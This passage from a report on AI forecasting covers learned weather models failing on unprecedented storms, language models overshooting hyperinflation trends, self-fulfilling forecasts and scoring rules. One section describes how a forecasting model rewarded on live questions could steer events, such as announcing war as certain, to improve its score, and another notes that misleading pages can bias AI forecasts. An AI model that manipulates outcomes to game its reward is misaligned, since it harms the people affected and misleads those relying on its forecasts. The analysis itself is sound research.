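The calculation assumes that all 30 crises are comparable. If 20 of them happened before some change, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, and are no longer a good guide to current ones, only ten remain and the upper limit rises to 26%.

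### Storms stronger than any in the record

Meteorologists use the term grey swans for weather events that are physically possible but so rare that the record doesn't contain one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created artificial ones by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model from NVIDIA. A cyclone's winds get stronger as the pressure at its centre falls, so they deleted every state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained other networks on the full data, and on a version also missing a quarter of the data, chosen at random from the states without strong cyclones.

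Five networks were trained on each dataset and tested on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The networks whose training data included strong storms forecast these cyclones fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The networks trained without strong storms failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts had the storm weaken at first and then strengthen only to about Category 3. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the training data, the network weakened it towards the range it was trained on.

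All these networks were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, so their average scores did not reveal the problem. False reassurance about a Category 5 cyclone is also among the most dangerous mistakes a warning system can make.

Removing strong storms from the training data for only one ocean did much less harm. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still forecast some of the Category 5 storms there, and did about as well as the fully trained networks on three of the 13. But training on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help, because those storms draw their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour.

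A real storm seems to confirm that learned models can apply what they learn in one region to another. In April 2024, 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, almost twice the highest amount for that area in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, report that GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. They concluded that the models had learned from similar storms in the training data, which had brought at least as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. The Dubai evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment, because they did not retrain the models without the similar storms, which would have taken a great deal of computing.

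Political forecasters could benefit in the same way, since a crisis that is new to one country may have happened in another. But they have less reason to expect the two cases to unfold in similar ways.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Researchers disagree about how well learned models forecast record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, identified events in 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for their location and calendar month. Counting every grid point and time separately, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Most of the learned models they tested were more accurate than ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast on temperature overall, but on the records the physics-based forecast was more accurate for heat, cold and wind at nearly all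 lead times. The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the highest value in training.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. Models trained to minimize squared error forecast the average of the possible outcomes, as in the example of the storm and the two towns, and that average is rarely high enough to set a record. The physics-based forecast was a single possible course of the weather, so it could reach extremes.

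Testing forecasts only on days when a record was broken can also mislead, because someone who forecast record heat every day would look excellent on those days. To address this, Zhang and colleagues repeated one comparison on events where the forecasts were above the record. The physics-based forecast was still more accurate, which answers this objection but not the one about averages.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead, using record heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score 24% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and an operational version of GenCast had one 21% lower. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, the share was 9% to 17%. A statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to about the same level,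 but its Brier score was still worse than those of the learned models.

The result depends partly on which temperature data the forecasts are scored against. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The learned models won clearly when scored against the operational analysis, which was part of their training data, but not consistently when scored against ERA5. They also won by 7% to 19% when scored against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations.

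This is the more relevant test for people who use probabilities, and it is good evidence that learned ensembles are better at forecasting record heat. It covers one variable in one year, so it doesn't overturn the findings on cold and wind. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the cyclone experiment either, because a record for one town in May may be well within what the model has seen in other places, so forecasting it may not require extrapolation.

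Cyclone forecasts show a similar mix of strength and weakness. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that in 2025 WeatherNext 2 forecast the position of about 90% of 41 cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble, but made peak winds too weak, partly because ERA5, which it was trained on, also underestimates them. Google's specialised cyclone model also learned from a database of historical cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that this model gained a day or more of lead time on both intensity and position, so the weakness isn't inherent in learned models.

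### A warmer climate

Climate change is a mild form of regime change, because it alters atmospheric conditions but not the laws of physics. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) tested AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with a ten-day forecast for every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049 in which the world was 2.9 degrees warmer than before industrialisation. The models stayed skilful in all three years, which suggests that the behaviour of weather over a few days changes little as the climate warms.

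But the forecasts drifted back towards the climate of the training data. Over ten days, Pangu-Weather's forecasts for 2049 cooled the world by 0.7 degrees and AIFS's by 0.4, while GraphCast's and AIFS's forecasts for 1955 warmed it by 0.3. GraphCast's global average for 2049 was about right only because its forecasts were too cool over land and too warm over the tropical oceans. The 2049 forecasts were compared with the output of a physics-based model, so the test measures agreement with that model, not with the real future climate.

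The same drift already affects forecasts of current conditions. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found that learned models predicted winter temperatures over northern land that resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, report that in longer simulations some learned models underestimate the warming of recent decades even when given the actual sea temperatures.

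### Language models and explosive growth

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a study from the institute that runs ForecastBench, found that more capable language models made worse forecasts of series that grow faster and faster and may suddenly stop.

The researchers tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. In the main tests on epidemics and prices, each model saw the early part of a series as plain numbers, without being told what they represented. It then gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, of its probability distribution for a later value. The researchers scored the distribution with CRPS.

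The table shows the rank correlation between capability and accuracy. A positive number means that more capable models forecast better.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics that grow and then decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
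| US measles cases 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases 1928–1962, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| US influenza, recent seasons | +0.14 |

Accelerating growth seems to cause the problem, since more capable models handled a sudden drop better when it followed steady growth. When growth accelerated, these models raised the upper end of their forecast range to match but left the lower end about where it was. When growth stopped, the upper end was far above the outcome.

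Yes-or-no questions hide this failure, so leaderboards that use only such questions would not reveal it. Suppose a price index stands at 100, and one model forecasts 150 in a year while another forecasts 15,000. Both might give a 95% chance that the index will rise. If it ends at 120, they get the same Brier score, but the second model's CRPS is far worse. Merrill and colleagues found this pattern in a computer strategy game, where more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (correlation +0.45) but worse on forecasts of quantities far ahead (−0.42).

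Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Providing context also largely removed the effect for house prices and weakened it for measles. It made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about those episodes.

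The most striking case was Brazil's hyperinflation of 1985 to 1989. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but decided to follow the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times the eventual value. Compounding can easily produce errors of that size. If prices double every two months, they rise about 17-million-fold in four years, so a forecast that extends the trend can be millions of times too high if the growth stops early.

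The study tested what makes models overshoot by comparing two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Larger size and further training each made the forecasts of collapsing series worse. Further training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the series for the smaller model and in 63% for the larger one.

Several features of the study probably exaggerate the effect. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because growth had stopped in them, which penalises forecasters who took continued growth seriously. The 19 cities also shared one national housing boom, so they are close to a single case. The strategy game and the measles records don't have the selection problem, because the researchers included all the kinds of game question and all the measles seasons with usable data.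 The correlations in those two datasets were weaker, and the margins of error only just excluded zero.

The models also worked without the news searches that tournament bots use, and mostly with very little reasoning. More reasoning might not have helped, since in the strategy game the effect was stronger among models that reasoned by default. The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, so we don't know whether models from late 2026 make the same mistake.

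### Too close to the past, or too far beyond it

The cyclone networks kept their forecasts too close to the past because they lacked examples of strong storms, and those trained with such storms forecast Category 5 cyclones much better. The language models extended a trend far beyond anything plausible. They contained the relevant information but gave it too little weight, so training them on more history about hyperinflation might not help. A developer could instead reward them for accurate numerical forecasts, including forecasts of extreme values, or make them first estimate how long such episodes usually last.

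Weather forecasters can also more easily tell when conditions are outside the model's training data. For example, they can compare the pressure at a storm's centre with the lowest in that data. Political forecasters have no comparable measure for a crisis, and may not realise that the rules have changed until several forecasts have failed.

### What could stand in for physics

Forecasters who doubt a learned weather model can also run a physics-based one. The equations of motion hold for storms stronger than any on record, and physics-based models can simulate such storms to fill gaps in learned models' training data. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that AI "shifts, rather than removes," the need for physics-based modelling. Physics-based models also make mistakes. When London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded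 every member of the physics-based ensemble forecast from 12 hours earlier.

Politics has nothing as dependable, and base rates probably come closest. Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered calculating weather forecasts from equations, also proposed that new wars start at a constant average rate and that their death tolls follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes wars rarer by the same factor. Clauset found that the 95 interstate wars fit both claims, even though they span nearly two centuries in which weapons, states and alliances changed greatly. Among the larger wars, a death toll ten times as high is about 30% as common.

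A change in the rules is also hard to detect from a few cases. Between 1823 and 1939, a large war (at least 26,625 battle deaths) began every 6.2 years on average. Between 1940 and 2003, one began every 12.8 years. That difference could be due to chance. When Clauset simulated histories in which the rules never changed, 62% contained a period at least as long and as peaceful. He estimated that the pattern would have to last about another century to give confidence that the rules had changed. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, likewise says that a few decades of relative peace show nothing statistically.

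This doesn't prove that nothing changed after 1945. Nuclear weapons may have made large wars much less likely, even if we couldn't yet detect it from the data. A change for the worse would be similarly hard to confirm. *UCDP*, a 2026 press release from Uppsala University, reports that conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since records began in 1946. Some of the eight were connected, such as Israel's conflicts with Iran and Syria, so they are weaker evidence of a new era than eight unrelated conflicts would be.

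Base rates are least informative about the worst events. Clauset puts the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years at 43%. Simple counting gives almost the same answer. One of the 95 wars in his data was that deadly, and about 52 wars are expected per century, so the chance is 1 − (94/95)⁵², or about 42%. But one case in 95 is compatible with a chance per war of anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.7%, which means a chance of about 1% to 95% over a century.

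A forecaster also has to decide which cases to count. About 190 countries make nearly 18,000 pairs, so at a rate of one new war every two years, a random pair has about a 0.003% chance of going to war in a given year. That is almost certainly much too low for two neighbours with a border dispute, since the risk of war, as Clauset notes, varies greatly between pairs. Counting only similar pairs gives a more relevant rate but leaves fewer cases to estimate it from.

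Theory can help when it identifies a limit. An epidemic stops growing once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If an infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, growth stops when two-thirds of people are immune. A forecaster who knows this won't predict more infections than there are people to infect. According to theories of hyperinflation, it ends when a government stops printing money to pay its bills, but these theories don't identify when a government will decide to stop. This may be why naming the series helped with COVID-19 but not with hyperinflation.

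Richardson also tried equations for arms races. In his model, a country's military spending rises with its rival's spending and falls with the burden of its own:

change in spending = k × rival's spending − a × own spending + g

Here k is how strongly a country reacts to its rival, a is the effect of the cost, and g represents lasting grievances. Unlike physical constants, these values vary between pairs of countries, so a forecaster has to estimate them for each pair. An election or a new leader can also change them suddenly.

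Simulation could supply more cases. The strategy game in the study by Merrill and colleagues can produce as many histories as the researchers want, and no model can have had access to the outcomes beforehand. This makes it a good test of whether a forecaster allows for sudden collapse. But a civilisation's treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the simulated worlds, and that figure depends on the game's rules and the programs playing it. A simulation of real governments would depend on its designers' assumptions about how leaders behave, which is what a forecaster is unsure about in an unprecedented crisis.

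## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Voters, investors, governments and enemies may respond to forecasts about them, whereas a storm does not. A forecast is self-affecting if publishing or using it changes the probability of the event. More data on the past doesn't solve this problem, because past events happened without the new forecast.

The best-known account is the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Merton imagines a sound bank in 1932 that is falsely rumoured to be insolvent. Enough depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money that the bank fails, and whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof. Merton points out that predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit.

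Merton also gives the example of war. If the leaders of two countries believe war between them is inevitable, each side arms itself against the other's supposedly offensive moves, and the expectation helps to cause the war. In a footnote, he mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true.

### Can a published forecast still be right?

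According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that invalidated it. He saw this as a basic difference between forecasting social and natural events.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon did so in a paper on elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which outsiders don't hear about, from public ones, which can change events. All three concluded that forecasters can allow for the effect of a public prediction when they make it.

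Suppose a conflict has a 60% chance of breaking out if nobody expects it, and that publishing a probability p alarms mediators into acting, so that the true probability becomes

R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

If the forecaster publishes 60%, the true chance falls to 30%. If she publishes 30%, the mediators do less and the true chance is 45%. Only a forecast of 40% stays correct after publication, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

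A forecast that remains accurate after it is published always exists if small changes in the published probability cause only small changes in the true probability. On a graph with the published probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting true probability on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1, the response is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. It must therefore meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal.

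Finding the right forecast is much harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know everything about how people will respond to the forecast, including how far they will believe her. The proof also doesn't hold in every setting. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

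Palacio-Vera also distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers who avoid a road with a predicted traffic jam, from people who do the same as they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run. With the second group, more than one forecast can come true. If a published 2% chance of a bank run leaves depositors calm and a published 95% chance makes them panic, both forecasts may be accurate. A forecaster judged only on accuracy would have no reason to prefer the 2% forecast.

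A forecast that people follow is sometimes useful. Gordon Moore's observation about the steady progress of computer chips became a schedule for the industry, and he called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts. Companies kept to the schedule because they expected their competitors to.

### Lucas's critique

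A government can also make a forecasting model inaccurate by acting on it. In the 1970s, many economists used statistical models of the economy to forecast and to compare policies. The models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that a model could forecast well and still be useless for comparing policies.

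In his example, businesses produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each partly mistakes general inflation for higher demand for its own product. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output 0.5% above normal. Everyone expects 2% inflation, and in the occasional year when it reaches 4%, output is 1% above normal. A model fitted to these years would correctly forecast an extra 0.5% of output for each extra point of inflation.

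Now the government uses the model to justify 4% inflation every year. At first, output is 1% above normal. Once businesses expect 4%, the inflation no longer surprises them, so the gain disappears but the inflation remains. The model described the old years accurately, but the policy changed the expectations that the model's pattern depended on.

Lucas acknowledged that the models were good at short-term forecasting and would probably improve. He credited their accuracy partly to economists constantly adjusting them for recent errors, which can track a drifting relationship without explaining it. A good record of forecasting next quarter's inflation was therefore no evidence that a model could compare the effects of different policies. He thought economists could still predict how people would respond to clear, well-understood rules, and concluded that policy makers should take citizens "into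 their confidence".

### When repeated updating works

Developers of machine-learning systems also adjust their models to recent errors by retraining them on new data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when retraining succeeds if the model is changing the data. Their theory covers models that make many individual predictions, but a single published probability can illustrate it.

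The expected squared error of a forecast p, when the public has reacted to a published forecast p′, is

error(p, p′) = (p − R(p′))² + R(p′)(1 − R(p′))

A forecast s is performatively stable if no other forecast p has a lower error(p, s), meaning that s best predicts the outcomes that follow from publishing it. A forecast p is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error(p, p), where each forecast is scored on the outcomes that would follow from publishing it.

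Retraining means publishing a forecast, observing how often the event then happens, and publishing that frequency next. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how much outcomes shift when the model changes, γ is how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β is how quickly the slope of the error changes as the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. A one-point change in the forecast must therefore change the true probability by less than one point. The mediators' response meets this condition, with a slope of 0.5. If people react more strongly, so that the true probability is 0.9 − 1.2p, the forecasts swing ever wider:

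| Forecast | True probability 0.6 − 0.5p | True probability 0.9 − 1.2p |
|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 60% | 50% |
| After 1 update | 30% | 30% |
| After 2 updates | 45% | 54% |
| After 3 updates | 37.5% | 25.2% |
| After 4 updates | 41.3% | 59.8% |
| After 5 updates | 39.4% | 18.3% |
| After 6 updates | 40.3% | 68.1% |

In the first case, each update halves the forecast's distance from 40%. In the second, a stable forecast still exists at about 41%, but each round of ordinary retraining increases the distance from it by a fifth, until the forecasts jump back and forth between 0% and 90%.

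Smaller steps would help the forecasts settle. If the forecaster in the second case moves only halfway towards each new frequency, her forecasts go from 50% to 40%, 41% and 40.9%. But she never observes the true probability, only whether each conflict happened. Reliably telling a 30% chance from a 50% chance takes about 90 cases at each probability, and there have been only about a hundred wars between states since 1816.

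The theory also assumes that the same forecast always causes the same reaction. People who have seen several forecasts fail may stop paying attention, which would change the reaction while the forecaster was still learning it.

### When the best-scoring forecast is not an honest one

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In the mediators' case, the stable forecast of 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. Publishing 42.5% scores slightly better, even though the true chance is then 38.75%. The more alarming forecast makes peace more likely, and so makes the outcome easier to predict.

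The difference can be much larger if people follow the forecast. Suppose publishing a forecast p makes the true probability of a conflict 0.1 + 0.8p, because each side arms itself when it expects a war. Retraining converges to a forecast of 50%, which is perfectly calibrated but has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Announcing that war is certain makes its true probability 90%, while announcing that it is impossible makes it 10%, and both forecasts have an expected score of 0.10. Optimizing only for the score would therefore not favor preventing the war over causing it.

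Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved a general version of this result, that a forecast can pass every calibration test and still have the largest possible error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower the error, learning (predicting the current situation better) and steering (changing the situation into one that is easier to predict). A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that steering may explain some human overconfidence, since people who are confident of success are sometimes more likely to succeed.

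Language models trained to forecast past questions have no incentive to influence outcomes, because those outcomes are already settled. The incentive could appear if developers rewarded a model for its accuracy on live questions while the public was following its forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson describe a way to avoid this in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, in which training ignores whatever the model gains by influencing the outcome.

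### Opponents who do the unexpected

Mediators and depositors respond to a forecast without trying to prove it wrong, but an enemy may want to do so. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which an event never happens if its published probability is 50% or more, and always happens if it is lower. No stable forecast exists because the response jumps at 50%, so repeated retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0% and 100%.

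Perdomo's later paper shows that a forecaster can stay calibrated even here by choosing her forecasts at random. If she tosses a coin to decide between publishing 49% and 50%, the event happens about half the time, which is close to both forecasts. But her forecasts are useless to anyone planning a defence, because every event she put at 49% happens and none of those she put at 50% do.

A defender may do better by being unpredictable than by predicting. Suppose a government can guard only one of two sites, and an attack on an unguarded site does 3 units of damage at the port and 1 at the depot. A forecast identifies the port as the likely target. If the government always guards the port, the enemy attacks the depot and does 1 unit of damage. If it guards the port on a random 75% of days and the depot on the others, the expected damage is 0.75 wherever the enemy attacks. This cuts the expected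 damage by a quarter without the government knowing which site the enemy will choose.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Perdomo and colleagues show that the same is true when people adapt to a bank's credit-scoring model, for example by changing how many credit lines they have open. The bank's best model has the lowest error after applicants adapt, which matches the definition of a performatively optimal forecast.

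Keeping a forecast secret only partly solves the problem. A bank that privately rates a borrower as risky may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default even though she never sees the rating. Secrecy is also harder if both sides use the same commercial language model, since an enemy could ask it the same question and get a similar answer.

### Many people with the same forecast

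Shared forecasts can turn small individual errors into large collective ones. Suppose a bank can survive if up to 100 of its 1,000 largest depositors withdraw their money, and each depositor relies on a forecaster who wrongly predicts the bank's failure 5% of the time. If they all use different forecasters whose errors are independent, about 50 of them withdraw and the bank is practically certain to survive. If they all use the same forecaster, each gets equally accurate advice, but 5% of the time all 1,000 withdraw and the bank fails.

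*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about a recession, which an AI forecast could help cause by frightening investors. It also warns that people could bias AI forecasts by publishing misleading pages for the systems to find.

So far there is little evidence that AI is making people's forecasts more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the biases of language models with those of forecasters on Metaculus. Before ChatGPT's release, the correlation was 0.87, which suggests that the models had picked up human biases from their training text. After the release it fell to −0.28, though it should have stayed high or risen if people had begun to copy the models.

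The correlation may have fallen because forecasters noticed the models' biases and corrected for them, but a change in the kinds of question asked could have a similar effect. The paper still warns that AI could become a "bias lock", confirming people's existing errors before they see evidence against them. This is plausible, but the fall in the correlation doesn't support it.

### What experiments have measured

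Elections provide the best measurements of how people react to forecasts. In *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020), 1,171 people played a five-round voting game. Each player belonged to a team and could pay $1 to vote for it. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a randomly chosen vote share and chance of winning for each team.

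Compared with even odds, a 70–30 forecast reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points and a 90–10 forecast reduced it by 6.9. The projected vote shares had no detectable effect. In a separate survey, Westwood and colleagues found a likely reason. When people read that a candidate would probably get 55% of the vote, they expected her to get 56.5% on average. When they read the equivalent forecast, an 87% chance of winning, they expected 64.6%.

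Real elections have so far shown much less effect. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) showed some voters in the 2010 US governor elections a poll with a close race, and others a poll of the same race with a wide margin. The polls changed how close people thought the race was, but not whether they voted. For the 2014 elections, the researchers sent similar information on postcards to about 80,000 households and checked official turnout records. They could rule out an increase in turnout of more than 0.8 percentage points from the closer poll.

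Some recipients probably never read their postcards, but that objection doesn't apply to the 2010 experiment, which measured people's beliefs before and after they saw the polls. The more important difference is that Gerber and colleagues tested polls, and vote shares had no detectable effect in the voting game either, so the two results are compatible. There seems to be no large field experiment with probabilities like those that AI forecasters publish.

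Lower turnout changes the result only if it affects one side more. Suppose a candidate leads 52% to 48% and turnout is 60% on both sides. If turnout falls by 3.4 points among her supporters alone, her lead shrinks from four points to about one. If it falls equally on both sides, her lead stays the same. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players in their game reacted differently to being ahead or behind.

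Forecasts can also affect markets. On the night of the 2018 US elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. This is one episode, and traders were watching the same vote counts, but the timing suggests the forecast had some influence.

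Prediction markets have grown much larger since then. People bet more than $3.5 billion on the 2024 presidential election on Polymarket alone, according to Undark (2026). A market that large is expensive to manipulate, because someone who pushes a price from 50 to 60 cents without good reason offers other traders an expected profit of 10 cents on every contract they sell. But many markets on political questions are very small, which makes them cheaper to manipulate. Language models often stay close to the market price they see, so a manipulated price could carry over into AI forecasts that appear independent.

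Forecasts can also affect whether people accept a result. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) reports a survey in which over a third of likely voters said they would trust an election less if its result went against the odds on prediction markets. Unlikely candidates sometimes win, so some results will go against the odds even if the markets are perfectly calibrated.

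*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports the most direct experiment on AI, in which 201 people played a game based on Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle. In the usual version, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the box and a smaller sure prize. The closed box contains money only if the AI predicted that the player would take it alone. For some players, the AI always predicted that they would take both, regardless of their earlier choices. More of these players took both over five rounds, so the AI's predictions became more accurate. When it always predicted that players would take only the closed box, its accuracy stayed about the same.

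An arbitrary prediction can therefore come true and make an AI look skilful. But this game gives people a good reason to adapt. If the AI always predicts that players will take both boxes, the closed box is always empty, so anyone who takes it alone gets nothing and learns to take both. The prediction changes the players' rewards as well as their beliefs, whereas a published forecast of an election or a war doesn't normally change people's rewards directly.

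### How far the problem reaches

Most forecasts influence their outcomes too little for this to matter. Suppose the mediators hardly notice the forecast, and the true probability is 0.6 − 0.02p. A forecaster who ignores her own influence and publishes 60% is then wrong by only 1.2 points, which adds about 0.00014 to her expected Brier score. In the original example, where the true probability is 0.6 − 0.5p, the same mistake adds 0.09.

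Many political questions have outcomes that published forecasts don't affect. A court doesn't usually decide a case differently because a bot gave one side a 70% chance, and last month's unemployment rate is already settled when people forecast the official figure. Most questions in forecasting tournaments are like this or attract too little attention for forecasts to affect the outcome. The ties between bots and professional forecasters in 2026 are therefore good evidence about forecasts that don't affect events, but weak evidence about forecasts that governments act on.

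Some physical forecasts can also change what they forecast. A river forecast can change the river's flow if it leads a dam operator to release water early. Perdomo notes that climate forecasts shape policies that affect future weather. Whether a forecast affects its own outcome depends on whether someone who learns of it can change that outcome and has a reason to. A forecast of tomorrow's storm doesn't affect the storm because nobody can change it.

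### Warnings that work

A cyclone warning can save lives without changing the cyclone. If a town evacuates and nobody dies, meteorologists can still compare the forecast wind and track with what instruments recorded. A warning of war can't be checked this way, because the people who act on it are trying to prevent the war itself.

Suppose a system gives each of 100 crises a 60% chance of war, which is correct if nobody intervenes. Mediators act on every warning and cut the risk to 30%, which prevents about 30 of the 60 expected wars. The system's Brier score is 0.30, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%, so it seems to exaggerate even though its warnings worked. *Save 2050* warns that people quickly lose trust in a system whose forecasts seem to fail in this way.

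*Save 2050* recommends wording such forecasts as "if no action is taken, then ...". The system could give a 60% chance of war without mediation and a 30% chance with it, and scorers would use only the forecast that matched what the mediators did. On the 100 crises, the 30% forecasts would get a Brier score of 0.21, the best possible for events with that probability. But the score would not measure the accuracy of the 60% forecasts, so it could not show whether the mediation was necessary.

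Comparing crises that had mediation with crises that didn't can also mislead, because mediators go where the danger is greatest. Suppose half the crises have an 80% chance of war and the other half 40%. Mediators act only on the dangerous half and cut the risk there to 40%. War then breaks out in 40% of each group, and mediation seems to have achieved nothing even though it halved the risk.

An agency could solve this by having its system forecast every case, sealing all the forecasts, and releasing a randomly chosen half. The sealed half would show how accurate the system is when nobody acts on its forecasts, and the difference in outcomes between the halves would show the effect of the warnings. Detecting a fall in risk from 60% to 30% would take about 40 cases in each group. Withholding forecasts might be acceptable when the stakes are low, as with road congestion, but few governments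 would withhold warnings of war for an experiment.

A forecaster of wars could instead give probabilities for earlier steps that mediators have not had time to influence, such as whether troops will gather at a border by Friday. These steps are more common than wars, and forecasts of them are easier to score. The scores show whether the system can detect a developing crisis, but not whether the crisis would have ended in war.

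## From forecasting to advising on strategy and policy

A government that consults a forecaster about a crisis usually wants to know both how likely war is and how that risk would change if it imposed sanctions, offered talks or did nothing. An accurate forecast of what will happen may not answer the second question.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) explain the difference in *Prediction Policy Problems* with two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds needs to know only the chance of rain to decide whether to take an umbrella to work, but a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

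Suppose carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of bother and getting wet is 5. The umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is above 20%. Now suppose a rain dance is also 1 unit of bother and rain is worth 5. The dance is worth doing only if it raises the chance of rain by more than 20 percentage points. A reliable 90% forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry the umbrella but not whether to dance, because the rain may be coming anyway.

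In general, if X is the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, then

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct value of the decision, which depends on the outcome, so estimating it requires a forecast. The second is the value of the outcome multiplied by how much the decision changes it, so estimating it requires knowledge of causes. The second term is zero for umbrellas, which don't affect the rain, and the first is zero for rain dances, whose only purpose is to bring rain. Both terms matter for sanctions, which reduce trade whatever happens and may also change the risk of war.

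Most decisions about the weather, like whether to carry an umbrella, require predicting it but not influencing it. An official who orders an evacuation doesn't need to know how it will affect the storm, so a better storm forecast leads fairly directly to a better decision.

Some social decisions are like this too. A hip or knee replacement is painful and its benefits take months to appear, so it does little good for a patient who soon dies of something else. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the medical claims of 65,395 older Americans who had the operation, and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4% of all the patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with about 44% of the 1% the model rated riskiest. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery may have caused them.

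They estimated that giving the riskiest tenth of operations to other eligible patients would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year, but would delay surgery for about 38,500 patients who would have lived. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that in each field the benefits came at no net cost to the government. They recommend more development and careful evaluation before anyone uses such algorithms widely.

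### How an accurate forecast can give the wrong advice

Suppose half of all international situations are crises and half are calm. Governments impose sanctions in 90% of crises and 10% of calm situations. The table shows what happens in 2,000 such situations.

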